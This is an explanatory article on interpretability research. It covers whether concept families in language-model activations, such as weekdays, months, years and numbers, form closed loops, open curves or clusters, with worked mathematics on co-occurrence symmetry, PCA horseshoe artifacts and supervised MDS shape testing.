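# Discreteness, boundaries and saturation: why concept families in neural networks rarely form closed surfaces

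## What would it mean for a family of concepts to form a closed surface?

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer turns lists of numbers into new lists of numbers. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one list, called an activation, for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model that much of this research uses, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so we can think of it as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

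A concept family is a group of related concepts, such as the seven days of the week, all temperatures or the names of countries, whose activations researchers often study together. The family's activation set is the set of activations that a network produces when members of the family occur in its input. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activations for nine families, most of them with simple sentence templates. They used 150 sentences of the form "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" for temperature, 420 sentences that named a time and a day for the days of the week, and about 4,000 sentences that gave a latitude and a longitude and stopped before the country's name for countries. They took the activation at the last token in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and labelled the days of the week a circle, the temperatures a line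 and the places a hierarchical tree.

The surfaces of a ball and a ring doughnut are closed because each has a finite extent, no edge, and two dimensions everywhere. The one-dimensional equivalent is a circle. Of the three labels, only the circle names a shape of this kind, because a line over a limited range of temperatures has two ends, and a tree has many ends as well as forks where branches meet. Determining whether the labels fit the activations requires some exact vocabulary.

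### Edges, ends and two meanings of "closed"

A manifold is a set that looks like a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space near each point. Its dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move, and this number is the same throughout each connected piece. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because any short stretch of it is a slightly bent piece of line. A figure eight is not a manifold because four arms meet at the crossing, and no piece of a line looks like that. A tree is not a manifold for the same reason, since its branches meet at forks.

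Mathematicians also allow manifolds with a boundary. Such a manifold looks like half a line or half a plane near a boundary point. Both ends of a segment are boundary points, and so is every point on the rim of a disc. A set in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points, which are the points its members come arbitrarily close to. A closed manifold is a compact manifold with no boundary.

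| Set | Compact? | Boundary points | Closed manifold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Yes | None | Yes |
| Segment [0, 1] | Yes | 0 and 1 | No |
| Open interval (0, 1) | No: the limit points 0 and 1 are missing | None | No |
| Seven separate points | Yes | None | Yes, of dimension zero |

An open interval is a segment without its endpoints. Removing a boundary this way never produces a closed manifold, because the set also stops being compact. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) do the same in a footnote to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They study a network's outputs, which are probability distributions over a small set of answers. With three possible answers, the distributions fill a triangle, and each corner gives one answer a probability of 1. Wurgaft and colleagues keep only the distributions that give every answer a probability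 above zero, because the full triangle has edges and corners and so is not a smooth manifold. The remaining set has no boundary, but it is no longer compact.

Every connected, compact one-dimensional manifold, with or without boundary, is a circle or a line segment, up to bending and stretching. A family whose values vary along a single continuous scale, with no gaps and no missing limit points, therefore either returns to where it started or has exactly two ends.

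The word "closed" means different things for sets and manifolds. The segment [0, 1] is a closed set because it contains its limit points, but it is not a closed manifold because it has endpoints. "Boundary" also has two meanings. When a circle is treated as a subset of the plane, every point on it is a boundary point, since any small disc around that point contains points both on and off the circle. As a manifold, however, the circle has no boundary. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) loosely defines "compact" as "closed and bounded", which is correct but does not determine whether the set has edges.

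"Surface" suggests two dimensions, but the same model makes sense for a curve, and the weekday circle is its best-known candidate. In any dimension it makes four demands on a concept family:

- The values form a continuum, and so do their activations. Between Monday and Tuesday there has to be something.
- The set has no edge, so no value is the last one in any direction.
- The set is bounded and contains its limit points.
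- The set has one dimension throughout, and that dimension is at least one.

The last clause excludes finite sets of isolated points, which technically count as closed manifolds of dimension zero because flat space of dimension zero is a single point. A family of separate points therefore has no edge, but it fails the requirement to form a continuum. Country names look like such a family, since no country lies halfway between Chad and Peru. Temperature, if it fails a requirement, fails the one about edges. Anyone who argues against a closed-surface model has to say which requirement the family fails, because different measurements are relevant to each.

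### The calendar, the data, the region and the curve

"The weekdays lie on a circle" can describe four different objects. The first is the set of the concept's possible values, which is circular by calendar convention because Monday follows Sunday. These values are either the seven names or, if we count the hours too, every moment of a repeating week. The second is the set of recorded activations, which is always finite. The third is the region that activations could occupy if the network read every suitable sentence. The fourth is a curve that a researcher drew through the data.

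The closed-surface model is a claim about the region. Any finite sample is a closed manifold of dimension zero, whatever the concept, so its topology can't be used to test the model. Strictly speaking, even the region is finite, because a network with a finite vocabulary and a limited input length can take only finitely many texts as input. "Continuum" must then mean roughly that, as inputs are added, the gaps between activations keep shrinking until they make no difference to the later layers.

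To construct the curve, Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and took the activations at layer 28. They compressed these to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then averaged the activations for each correct answer, which gave seven centroids, one per day. Finally, they ran a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic polynomials, through the centroids in order.

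Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, built the weekday curve in the same way, with a periodic spline, which returns to its starting point by construction. An open spline would pass through the same centroids just as exactly but would have two ends. A loop is the more natural choice because Monday's centroid sits next to both Tuesday's and Sunday's, but every point between two centroids still comes from interpolation. Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that all these points correspond to meaningful values. They argue that supporting it requires showing that intermediate activations occur naturally and that they affect the network's behaviour as an intermediate value should. Their tests on the weekdays favoured seven separate states.

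A fitted curve can also lie far from the data in places. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) reports that the splines pass through regions where activations are sparse, and that the spline through 22 letters of the alphabet lies further from the recorded activations than the spline through the weekdays. The paper proposes a rival method, so its comparison may be biased, but this finding is plausible. The fitting procedure does not detect the problem. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) point out in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* that manifold-learning algorithms find some smooth structure in any data, because they fit a manifold without testing for one.

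The field's inconsistent use of "manifold" blurs these distinctions further. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, fits splines to obtain its "non-linear manifolds", so the word there refers to a curve fitted by the researcher. Bhalla and colleagues take it as a working assumption that the representations themselves are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense, and concede in a footnote that the term is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

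### When activations inherit the shape of the concept

Modell and colleagues propose an explicit link between the shape of a concept and the shape of its activations. They define a concept (their word is "feature") as a metric space, which is a set with a distance between any two members. A concept that is only present or absent is a set with one member. A hierarchy is a discrete set with distances measured along a tree, the years of a century are an interval, and a cyclic concept is a circle with distances measured along the arc. They also assume that an activation is a sum of contributions, one for each concept present in the input, and that each contribution is a strength multiplied by a unit vector.

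Their continuous correspondence hypothesis is about the direction v. For an input x in which the concept has the value z(x), say the year 1950, it states that

v(x) = φ(z(x)),

where φ is a continuous, one-to-one map from the values of the concept to the unit sphere in activation space. Continuous means that the direction never jumps when the value changes only slightly. One-to-one means that two different values never share a direction.

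Modell and colleagues also assume that the set of values is compact. By a textbook theorem, the map's inverse is then continuous too, so the map is a homeomorphism, meaning that it preserves shape. To prove this, suppose the directions φ(z₁), φ(z₂), … converge to φ(z). By compactness, some subsequence of the values z₁, z₂, … converges to a value z′ in the set. By continuity, the directions of that subsequence converge to φ(z′). They also converge to φ(z), so φ(z′) = φ(z), and z′ = z because the map is one-to-one. The values can therefore accumulate only at z, so directions that lie close together come from values that lie close together.

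Under the hypothesis, a network cannot close up a family that has ends, because a homeomorphism preserves the number of pieces that remain after removing a point. Removing an interior point splits a segment in two, but removing an end leaves it in one piece. A circle stays in one piece whichever point one removes. A segment of values therefore becomes a curve with exactly two ends, however much it bends through the network's thousands of dimensions. A circle of values becomes a loop, and m separate values become m separate points.

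All the conditions do some work. Without compactness, the half-open interval [0, 2π) can wind once around a circle, continuously and without hitting any point twice, and its one end disappears into the loop. (Modell and colleagues do write hues as [0, 2π) and dates as [0, 365), but they measure distance the short way round, which makes both families circles from the start.)

If the map is not one-to-one, a segment can close into a loop because both of its ends land on the same point. For example, the hours from midnight to midnight would form a loop in a network that gave the two midnights the same activation. Conversely, a circle flattened onto a line becomes a segment, with two ends that the concept does not have. Flat plots of activations carry a related risk, because projection onto two dimensions is continuous but may put distinct activations on the same spot. Modell and colleagues found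 that the weekday and month loops bend a good deal in a third dimension, which the familiar two-dimensional pictures do not show.

Without continuity, the set can split apart. If a network placed all temperatures below freezing in one part of activation space and the rest in another, a single segment of values would become two separate pieces.

If a family has finitely many values, every map on it is continuous, because no value has others arbitrarily close to it. For the weekdays, the hypothesis therefore claims only that the seven days have seven different directions, which gives seven points. A ring follows only if the family also includes the times between days, and whether a network represents those times in the same place as the days is an empirical question.

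Real activations also encode the rest of the sentence. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes an activation as φ(z) + η(ξ), where z is the concept's value and ξ is everything else in the input. The theorem applies only to φ(z). Context adds its own variation, so the full set of activations can have many more dimensions than the concept. Averaging over contexts removes this variation, up to a constant shift, only if the contexts do not vary systematically with the concept's value, and Modell assumes that they do not. If cold days instead appear mostly in sentences about skiing, the centroid for 20 degrees Fahrenheit will partly encode skiing.

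Modell and colleagues tested the hypothesis in an actual network, using the years 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early language model. They isolated the contribution of the year with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned list. They then linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured its distance from 1900 along the links. The order of these distances matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match). On a closed loop the distance from 1900 would have risen and then fallen again, so this is decent evidence for a curve with two ends. It is weaker evidence for continuity, because a row of separate points in the right order could produce the same correlation.

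The test also can't detect differences in spacing. More recent years lay further apart on the curve, and a logarithmic scale fitted the distances much better than a linear one, but the two scales are topologically identical. The curve ends at 1900 and 1999 because the researchers collected no data outside that range. Modell's later data have edges for the same reason, since they cover only songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and places inside a rectangle around the mainland United States.

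### Who assumes a closed surface, and why anyone would want one

Few authors defend the closed-surface model outright, but its two assumptions, compactness and the absence of a boundary, appear separately. Modell and colleagues assume compactness, which they describe as standard in manifold learning, but they allow a boundary, and their own example of the years has two ends. Robinson and colleagues write that many AI papers, if not most, tacitly assume that the data lie near a manifold of low curvature without boundary. This does not imply a closed manifold either, since an infinite plane would satisfy it. Robinson and colleagues raise the assumption only to test it, and their result is negative for the input vectors of four language models. Neither paper claims a closed manifold, though a reader would arrive at one by combining compactness from the first with the absence of a boundary from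 the second.

When researchers list the shapes they expect, they include both closed and open ones. Bhalla and colleagues assume "compact smooth submanifolds" in their theory, but they test it on artificial data containing eight types of shape, of which only the circles, spheres and tori (doughnut surfaces) are closed. The Möbius strips, rolled-up sheets, helices, discs and segments all have edges or ends. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, found circles, lines and clusters within temporal reasoning alone.

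The model is still attractive, mostly because a circle has no edges and so avoids two problems that arise at the ends of a segment. A point at the end of a segment has neighbours on only one side, so estimating local density by counting neighbours within a fixed distance gives about half the correct value, and a local average is biased inwards. Edges also complicate steering, in which a researcher changes an activation while the network runs and observes the effect on later layers or the output. A step along a segment may go past the end into a region that no input produces.

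A circle also has a convenient coordinate. If the weekdays are numbered k = 0 to 6 and day k is placed at the angle 2πk/7, "four days later" is a rotation by four sevenths of a full turn from any starting day, so Friday needs no special rule for wrapping into the next week. The alphabet doesn't wrap around, so there is no letter four places after X. Two cyclic quantities together give a torus, with one angle for each. Not every closed surface has such convenient coordinates. A sphere has no edge, but latitude and longitude break down at the poles, where all longitudes meet.

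## Which concept families loop back, and which have ends?

According to Modell and colleagues, the activations of a family take on the shape of its values, so months should form a loop and years a curve with two ends. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this difference to how often two words appear near each other in text. Allowing for how common each word is, December appears near January about as often as near November, while 2020 appears near 2019 far more often than near 1700. They derive the curves for both kinds of family from this statistic.

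### From word counts to positions

Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j appear together in a short window of text. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this with a normalised co-occurrence matrix, which has one entry for every pair of words:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

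The entry is −2 for words that never occur together, 0 for unrelated words, and 1 for words that occur together three times as often as expected by chance. It can't exceed 2.

The theory concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which are simpler than language models. They learn from co-occurrence alone and give each word the same vector in every sentence. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that the eigenvectors of M give a good approximation of these vectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales by a factor λ, its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of every word's vector, scaled by √|λ|, so large eigenvalues produce long axes. If the vectors have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues, the inner product of the vectors for words i and j is exactly Mᵢⱼ. The positions of the months relative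 to one another then depend only on the entries of M for pairs of months.

The main assumption is about those entries. Every word in a family gets a coordinate x, such as 4 for April, and M depends only on the distance between coordinates:

Mᵢⱼ = C(dist(xᵢ, xⱼ))

The function C, called the kernel, gives the co-occurrence at each distance. Under this assumption, March and May co-occur as strongly as August and October, because both pairs are two months apart. Physicists would call this translation symmetry. It is a strong condition, but Karkada and colleagues found that it describes English Wikipedia well, and that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance. The one clear exception is a month paired with itself, which shifts all the eigenvalues by the same amount and does not change the eigenvectors.

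Loops and lines differ only in the definition of distance. On a loop, which has periodic boundary conditions, distance is the number of steps along the shorter way round, so December and January are one step apart. On a line, which has open boundary conditions, distance is the difference between two positions, and the first and last words have neighbours on only one side.

### Four words on a loop and on a line

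Suppose four words, A, B, C and D, are evenly spaced along a loop or a line, and the normalised co-occurrence of two words is 0.5 to the power of the number of steps between them. A word then has a co-occurrence of 1 with itself, 0.5 with a neighbour and 0.25 with a word two steps away. The loop and the line differ only in the value for A and D, which is 0.5 on the loop, where they are one step apart, and 0.125 on the line, where they are three steps apart.

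Principal component analysis first centres the vectors, meaning that it subtracts their average. Three components remain:

| | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop: eigenvalue | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Loop: positions of A, B, C, D | 0.61, 0, −0.61, 0 | 0, 0.61, 0, −0.61 | 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25 |
| Line: eigenvalue | 1.0 | 0.5625 | 0.375 |
| Line: positions of A, B, C, D | −0.63, −0.32, 0.32, 0.63 | 0.38, −0.38, −0.38, 0.38 | 0.19, −0.39, 0.39, −0.19 |

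On the loop, the first two components put the words at the corners of a square, on a circle of radius 0.61. The points lie on a circle because the two components have equal eigenvalues, and unequal ones would stretch it into an ellipse. On the line, the first component runs from A to D in order and the second raises A and D above B and C, so the words form a U. With all three components, neighbours are 1 apart in both cases. A and D are also 1 apart on the loop, but 1.32 apart on the line.

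The equal pair comes from symmetry. Moving every word on the loop one step along leaves the matrix as it was, so it must turn an eigenvector into an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. It turns the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) into (0, 1, 0, −1), which is a new direction. On the line, the same move would push D off the end. The only symmetry left is reversing the order, and reversal turns each eigenvector into itself or its negative, so it never produces a partner. (The loop's third component has no partner either, because shifting an alternating pattern only flips its sign. This happens once in any loop with an even number of words.)

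### The general formulas

Karkada and colleagues place the words of a family at equal spacing between −1 and 1, so that a full lap of a loop has length 2. Their Proposition 1 covers loops with any kernel. For N words, the position of word i after centring is

wᵢ = √(2/N) · [√λ₁ cos(k₁xᵢ), √λ₁ sin(k₁xᵢ), √λ₂ cos(k₂xᵢ), √λ₂ sin(k₂xᵢ), …]

Here kₙ = πn, so the nth wave completes n cycles per lap. The eigenvalue λₙ is the sum of C(dist(x, 0)) · cos(kₙx) over all the words' coordinates x, and it measures how much of that wave the kernel contains. For the four words, λ₁ = 1 + 0 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.75, and the radius is √(2/4) · √0.75 = 0.61, as in the table. Sine and cosine share an eigenvalue because the kernel has the same value for a step forward as for a step back. The proposition also holds for grids that wrap around in several directions, but spheres need an extension of the theory.

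The other two results assume an exponential kernel, exp(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the distance and σ sets how quickly co-occurrence fades. For a loop, Corollary 2 adds up this kernel over all laps, because a mention of January near April may refer to this year's January, last year's or next year's. For large N, it gives the waves of Proposition 1 with amplitudes

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²))

which take the place of √λₙ, up to an overall scale.

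Proposition 3 covers the line, where the formula for the amplitudes is the same. To see why, take the limit of large N, where multiplication by M becomes the integral (Hφ)(x) = ∫ exp(−|x − y|/σ) φ(y) dy, taken from −1 to 1. Differentiating twice shows that Hφ − σ²(Hφ)″ = 2σφ. If φ is an eigenfunction, so that Hφ = λφ, then λ(φ − σ²φ″) = 2σφ. This rearranges to φ″ = −k²φ with λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²), so every component is a wave whether or not the family has ends.

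What the ends change is the list of permitted k. On a loop, a wave has to join up with itself after one lap, and the sine and the cosine both manage this at k = πn. On a line there is nothing to join up. Each wave instead has to meet a condition on its slope at the two ends, and sines and cosines meet it at different values of k:

- for odd n, the component is a sine, with kₙ = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σkₙ);
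- for even n, it is a cosine minus its average, with kₙ = nπ/2 + arctan(kₙ / (1 + σ(1 + σ)kₙ²)).

Since kₙ appears on both sides of the equation, it has to be found numerically. With σ = 1, the eigenvalues are about 0.39, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.05 on the line, and 0.18, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05 on the loop. The first wave on the line completes only about two thirds of a cycle between the ends, so a plot of the first two components shows an open arc, which can bend far enough to look like a loop.

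The components after the first two are the "ripples" that earlier researchers had noticed in the curve that represents years. These shorter waves with smaller amplitudes make the curve undulate in further dimensions, while its broad shape stays an arc. Loops also have ripples, and the third component of the months bends their circle into a saddle, which accounts for the distortion that Modell and colleagues saw in three dimensions. Ripples also make it easier to read off the year with a linear probe, which is a fitted weighted sum of the coordinates. The probe can place a year only coarsely from the long waves, and each shorter wave adds resolution.

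### Months and years in real models

Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from co-occurrence in Wikipedia and compared the predicted curves with word embeddings they trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. They also compared them with vectors from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, which they gave prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776". In both sets of vectors, the months form a circle in calendar order, and the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open, rippled arc. The predicted curves match both sets closely, although the evidence is mostly plots.

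Most of the misfits have an identifiable cause. The word embedding for "May" sits off the circle because the word is also a verb, and the researchers left it out when they computed the components. When a prompt makes the meaning clear, the language model removes most of the distortion over successive layers. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that the wartime years break the translation symmetry. Gemma reads numbers one digit at a time, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations, which no theory based on distance in time would predict. The theory also usually gets the overall scale wrong, because the real matrix has many negative eigenvalues. It predicts the relative amplitudes and the wavelengths more accurately.

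Twelve months give few points from which to infer a loop, so Karkada and colleagues also trained embeddings that treat each date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The 365 date vectors also followed the predicted closed curves. This is much stronger evidence that the calendar forms a loop in word embeddings, but it doesn't show what lies between two dates or what a language model does with dates.

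The circle of months also survives the removal of the co-occurrences between months that supposedly create it. For every pair of months, the researchers replaced Pᵢⱼ with PᵢPⱼ in the matrix, which sets M to zero, and left all the other counts alone. The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but deleting sentences would also have changed how often months appear with other words. On the simple theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as words should reproduce those zeros and lose the circle. But with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months (again without May) still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the co-occurrences that the edit had erased.

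The explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August. If each such word has a preferred time of year, the yearly wave spans the whole vocabulary, and its eigenvalue grows with the number of seasonal words. The edit changes only 144 entries, too few to disturb the wave. In a smaller test, the twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not even recover the order of the months. So the months loop because much of the rest of the language follows the same yearly cycle, and reciting a family's names in a circle is not enough on its own to make it loop.

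This account is proven only for word embeddings. Language models match its predictions, which suggests that they reflect the same statistics, but nobody has edited the statistics of a language model's training text in this way to see whether its calendar circle remains.

### Three kinds of end

The equations for a line take no notice of why the list of words stops. There are at least three possible reasons.

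Some concept families end at a limit in the world. For example, no probability lies below zero, and nobody has an age before birth. Others end by convention. The English alphabet stops at Z because its users agree on 26 letters, while the Danish one continues to Å. Unlike these two kinds of end, a cut-off that the experimenter chose, such as Modell and colleagues' use of the years from 1900 to 1999, is not part of the concept.

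Researchers can distinguish a cut-off from other kinds of ends by moving it. If they add the years 1880 to 1899, the curve should get longer, and the activation for 1900 should become an ordinary interior point. Karkada and colleagues report that the shape of their curve for years hardly depends on the first and last year they choose, as one would expect if the choice of data determines where the arc ends. The English letters can't be extended in this way because nothing comes after Z.

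A family that loops back can still show two ends if the data cover only part of it. The months from January to June are at most five steps apart, so the shorter way round the year between any two of them is always the direct one. This makes the matrix for these six words the same as for six words on a line, and the theory predicts an open arc. Two ends are therefore weak evidence that a family is open unless the data cover all of it. January comes first only by convention, and December leads straight back to it, so the numbering of the months doesn't give the family an end.

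The two ends of a curve can be of different kinds. Wurgaft and colleagues found open curves for letters and for ages. Both ends of the alphabet are set by convention, but age starts at birth and stops, in any dataset, at the oldest age the researchers included. Where an end belongs to the concept itself, the activations could stop there, crowd together or show nothing special.

### Numbers: circles along a line

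Whole numbers from zero upwards have one end and then go on forever. Their written form loops all the same, since the last digit runs from 0 to 9 and starts again. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in the activations of three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They model the activation for a number a as a matrix multiplied by the list

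[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry gives a straight line, and each period T gives a circle that the numbers go round once every T steps. The line and one circle together make a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

The linear entry has a different value for every number, so it keeps the curve open however far the curve is extended. With the circles alone, 100 would land exactly on 0 and the curve would close, because all four periods divide 100.

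Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether the models use this structure. They ran a model on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted activation for the right number, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. The results below are for GPT-J, at the best layer for each fit. The last column uses the first nine principal components, which have as many free directions as the helix but assume no particular shape.

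| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 |

The helix does very well for addition and subtraction. On three of the other tasks it does worse than the nine components, so the activations must contain something about numbers that it leaves out. The comparison relevant to closure is between the helix, which never closes, and the circles, which close after 100 steps. The circles restore almost as much of the answer as the helix on every task.

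The activations give better evidence for an open curve. In GPT-J's first layer, the first principal component rises almost linearly from 0 to 99, and the distance between the activations for two numbers keeps growing as the difference between the numbers increases, though at a slowing rate. On a circle of period 100, 99 would be next to 0.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the linear component. Kantamneni and Tegmark picked the period of 100 partly because our number system has base 10, and the direction they fitted for its sine overlaps with the linear one. A wave with a period much longer than the range of the data would also look like a line. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already described models that approximate the size of an answer with low-frequency waves. Either way, the numbers up to 99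 don't loop back, but "linear plus periodic" is only one of several descriptions that would fit.

When Kantamneni and Tegmark included numbers up to 360, they also found a jump in the first principal component at 100. Each of these numbers is a single token in GPT-J, so the jump can't come from splitting them into pieces. Three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different region from shorter ones, at least in this early layer. If so, the helix from 0 to 99 has an end that arithmetic doesn't require, most likely because of how we write numbers. An endless helix would then be an extrapolation from the formula.

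Models represent numbers on circles, even though a line could hold the same information, plausibly because circles are more precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line closely to GPT-J's number activations (R² of 0.997), then added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Circles with short periods separate neighbouring numbers that a line or a large circle puts close together. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* gives the example of 17, which is very near 16 and 18 on the circle of period 100 but is odd while they are even.

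Later work supports the circles more than the line. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) tested six models from three families on numbers in ordinary sentences. Probes that assume a sum of waves did not perform systematically worse than the alternatives in any model.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Convergent Evolution* that a common way of detecting these waves can mislead. Researchers take the Fourier transform of the number vectors, which splits them into waves, and look for spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu, Zhou and colleagues found such spikes in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger spike at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data. Yet a linear probe did no better than chance at recovering the last digit from the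 LSTM's vectors, while it scored 85 on the transformer's, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The spike shows only that the average vectors for the ten last digits differ, and the scatter around those averages can still be large enough to hide the difference. This weakens claims that rest on spikes alone. The evidence for the helix is stronger because it also includes the patching results.

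Fu and colleagues also trained small models on addition in other bases. In base 10, the probes could recover remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15, modulo 3, 5 and 15. In these models, then, the circles come from the numerals, since quantity itself does not repeat every ten steps.

Llama 3.1 8B uses these number circles even for families that do loop. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. Its activations for the months lie on a circle, so a rotation by half a turn would give the answer. The model instead adds 6 and 8 with its ordinary number features, which have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 but not 12. It then converts the sum, 14, to February.

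## How can loops, lines and clusters be told apart in activations?

The circle of months and the arc of years are easiest to see in a plot of the first two principal components. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, and the plot keeps only the top two out of thousands. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, show that a featureless cloud of points, several separate clouds and a dinosaur outlined in a single line can all have the same principal components, so the components alone can't distinguish clusters from a curve. The plotted points contain more information than the components, but they can still mislead.

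### Why a line can look like a ring

PCA often turns an ordered family into an arch, which statisticians call the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed it using votes in the US House of Representatives. They defined the distance d between two members as roughly the share of 669 votes in 2005 on which the two disagreed. Because small distances are more reliable than large ones, they replaced d with 1 − exp(−d), which is close to d when d is small and levels off as d grows. They then applied multidimensional scaling (MDS), which turns a table of distances into positions. For ordinary straight-line distances, classical MDS gives the same picture as PCA. The 401 members fell on two horseshoes, one for each party.

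The underlying scale can be perfectly straight. Diaconis and colleagues considered points evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 1. With exact distances, MDS recovers the line. With the levelled-off distances, the first two components at position x are, up to scale and a constant,

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)).

The first component rises along most of the line, while the second is low at both ends and high in the middle, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. The first component peaks at about x = 0.93, after which the curve turns inwards. This is why the most extreme members of the House sit slightly inside the tips of the horseshoes.

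If similarity fades faster with distance, the arch can come close to a ring. Suppose two points have similarity exp(−θ|x − y|), where θ = 1 is the case above. The first component is then sin(a(x − ½)), where a solves a · cot(a/2) = −θ. For θ = 1, the ends of the plotted curve are 96% as far apart as its widest points. For θ = 20, they are just over a quarter as far apart, and the plot looks like a ring with a small gap. In the full space, however, the ends are still the two points farthest apart on the line. The plot doesn't show this because its two components account for only about a fifth of the variance.

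Karkada and colleagues used the same exponential similarity to predict the arc that years form. The activations for years do bend, and PCA shows the bend correctly, but the bend does not mean that the years are part of a loop.

Wave-shaped principal components are also weak evidence of a cyclic concept. According to Dyer and Kording, Shinn (2023) obtained them in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* from signals that were merely smooth, or brief and shifted in time. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* describes the same waves and horseshoes in the gene activity of human embryonic cells. *The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post, gives an example from the layers of a network, where one component grew steadily with depth and another peaked in the middle layers and then fell. But PCA also produces such regular patterns from a random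 walk.

Clusters can also make a PCA plot misleading, because the first component may separate the clusters. In Diaconis and colleagues' model of two parties, the first component separates the parties, the second orders the members of one, and the third orders the members of the other. A plot of the first two components can therefore show one party as an arch and the other as a short straight segment, even though both have the same internal arrangement in the model.

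A better first check for a loop than drawing a spline through the centroids is to compare distances in the full activation space. If a family loops back, its first and last values should be about as close as any other pair of neighbours. A periodic spline can't test this because it always joins the last value to the first, so it would connect 1999 to 1900 just as it connects December to January.

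### Testing a proposed shape

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), the method of Tiblias and colleagues, starts from a shape that the researcher proposes. Each activation has a label y between 0 and 1, such as 0 for 1 January and 1 for 31 December. The proposed shape is a formula for the ideal distance between two labels, where δ is the difference between them:

| Shape | Ideal distance | 1 January to early July (δ = 0.5) | 1 January to 31 December (δ = 1) |
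|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters | 0 for equal labels, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 |

The semicircle is an important competitor to the circle because, like a horseshoe, it bends without closing. The method then has three steps:

1. Ordinary MDS turns the ideal distances into ideal positions. It squares the distances to form a matrix D and computes B = −½HDH, where H subtracts the averages of the rows and columns. The leading eigenvectors of B, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the positions Y. Tiblias and colleagues kept three dimensions.
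2. A regression finds the linear projection W that best maps the activations X to these positions. With X and Y centred, W = YᵀX(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹. The small term αI, with α = 0.1, discourages overfitting.
3. The researcher applies W to activations that the regression did not use, and computes the stress

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²,

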